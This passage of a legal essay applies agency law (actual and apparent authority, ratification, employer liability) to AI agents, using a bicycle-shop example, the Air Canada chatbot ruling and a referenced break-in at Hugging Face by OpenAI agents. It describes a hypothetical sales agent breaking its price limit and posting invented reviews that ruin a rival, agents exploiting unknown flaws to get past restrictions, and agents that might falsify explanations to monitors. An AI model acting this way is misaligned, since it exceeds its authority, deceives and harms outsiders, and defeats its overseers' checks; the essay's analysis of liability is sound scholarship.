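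### Authority, ratification and liability in a bicycle shop

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop puts an AI agent on her website to answer customers and make sales. She tells it to sell forty bicycles by the end of the month and never to accept less than $300 for one.

The agent sells one for $200. It had no *actual authority* to do so, since actual authority covers only what the agent can reasonably take the principal to want, and the owner had ruled this price out. But she had put the agent in charge of sales, and the buyer didn't know about the limit. The agent therefore had *apparent authority*, which depends on what an outsider can reasonably believe from how the principal presents the agent. If a court applies the ordinary rule, the owner must deliver the bicycle for $200 and bear the $100 shortfall. A buyer who knew about the limit could not hold her to the sale.

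A Canadian case that Desai and Riedl mention had a similar result on different legal grounds. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discounted fare, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger for its carelessness.

Sales are still slow, so the agent posts fifty invented reviews claiming that a rival shop's bicycles have cracked frames. The rival loses $20,000 and the owner gains $5,000. Apparent authority does not help the rival much, because the rival never dealt with the agent or relied on what it said. The owner would be liable if she had asked for the reviews. Since she did not, her liability depends on what she does next and how carefully she supervised the agent.

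Suppose she discovers the reviews, understands what they are, and leaves them up because business is good. A court could find that she ratified them and treat them as if she had authorized them from the start. She would then be liable for the rival's $20,000 loss, not just her own $5,000 gain. Ratification normally requires her to know the important facts, and she cannot accept the profitable part of an act while rejecting the rest.

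Ratification gives the injured rival in the bicycle shop somebody to sue, but in the colonial era it could take away a victim's only defendant. In 1840 Joseph Denman, a British naval officer, burned the depots of Spanish slave traders on the West African coast and freed the people inside, without authority from London. One trader, Buron, sued him. The government had approved Denman's action afterwards, and in *Buron v Denman* (1848) an English court held that this made it an act of state, for which Denman was not personally liable. Nobody could then sue the Crown for such a wrong, so Buron got nothing. The same rule would leave other foreigners with nobody to sue when the government approved an officer's actions.

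If the owner removes the reviews as soon as she finds them, the rival has two main arguments left. One is that the owner was careless, perhaps because the agent had invented reviews before and she had not checked it since. The other is that she should answer for the agent as employers answer for employees. An employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the act. Whether courts should extend this rule to software is unsettled.

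Hugging Face would face similar questions if it sued OpenAI. OpenAI neither authorized nor ratified the break-in, so Hugging Face could not rely on the simplest grounds for liability. It would probably argue that OpenAI had been careless, and the warnings from May to July would be its best evidence. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of those warnings should have led to an earlier response.

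### What these rules leave uncovered

A human agent who injures an outsider usually owes compensation, even if the principal does not. An AI agent cannot owe or pay compensation, because it has no legal personality and no money. If the shop owner was careful and a court declines to treat her as an employer, the rival may have to show that the developer sold her a defective product. That can be expensive to prove, especially when the developer holds most of the records.

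The injured party also has to find out whose agent caused the harm. Hugging Face had its own security staff and outside specialists, but it did not know until OpenAI told it. A dentist whose patient files appear online may never find out. Kolt's principle of visibility addresses this problem, which must be solved before any liability rule can help the dentist.

All the agents in the Hugging Face attack belonged to one company. Suppose agents from a hundred firms had met on the same message board, and one had found a password, another had used it to break in, and a third had published the data. Each firm could say that its agent had done only a small part of the harm and that it had never heard of the other agents. Courts have rules for people who act together, but those rules generally require a common plan or shared knowledge, and in this case only the agents, not the firms, would have had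 one.

Desai and Riedl rely partly on technical limits to prevent such harm. Software usually deals with other companies' systems through interfaces that those companies control, so a shop's interface can refuse an absurd order for a thousand pizzas whatever the agent intended. This protects well against a mistaken agent, but less well against agents like those at Hugging Face, which used previously unknown flaws to get past the restrictions. Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain themselves so that users can correct or prevent an action. OpenAI's retrospective test of its monitoring supports this idea, provided that somebody reads the explanations in time and the agents have not falsified them.

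Other harms are lawful. The bicycle shop's agent might buy every spare wheel in the region before the summer, so that repair shops have to turn customers away. It would be acting within its authority and probably committing no legal wrong, so agency law would not help the repair shops. On the four-party account of alignment, the agent may still be misaligned, because it favours its user too heavily over society. Judging that requires deciding how much weight the repair shops' interests deserve, which agency law was not designed to do.

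Even a clear legal claim is of little use to an outsider if no court will hear it. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI in the United States. The ameers of Sind had treaties with Britain but had to rely on Lord Ashley's speech in the Commons. If an American company's agent published the records of a clinic in a poor country, the clinic would have better legal rights than the ameers did, but it would first have to identify the company and then pay for a lawsuit abroad.
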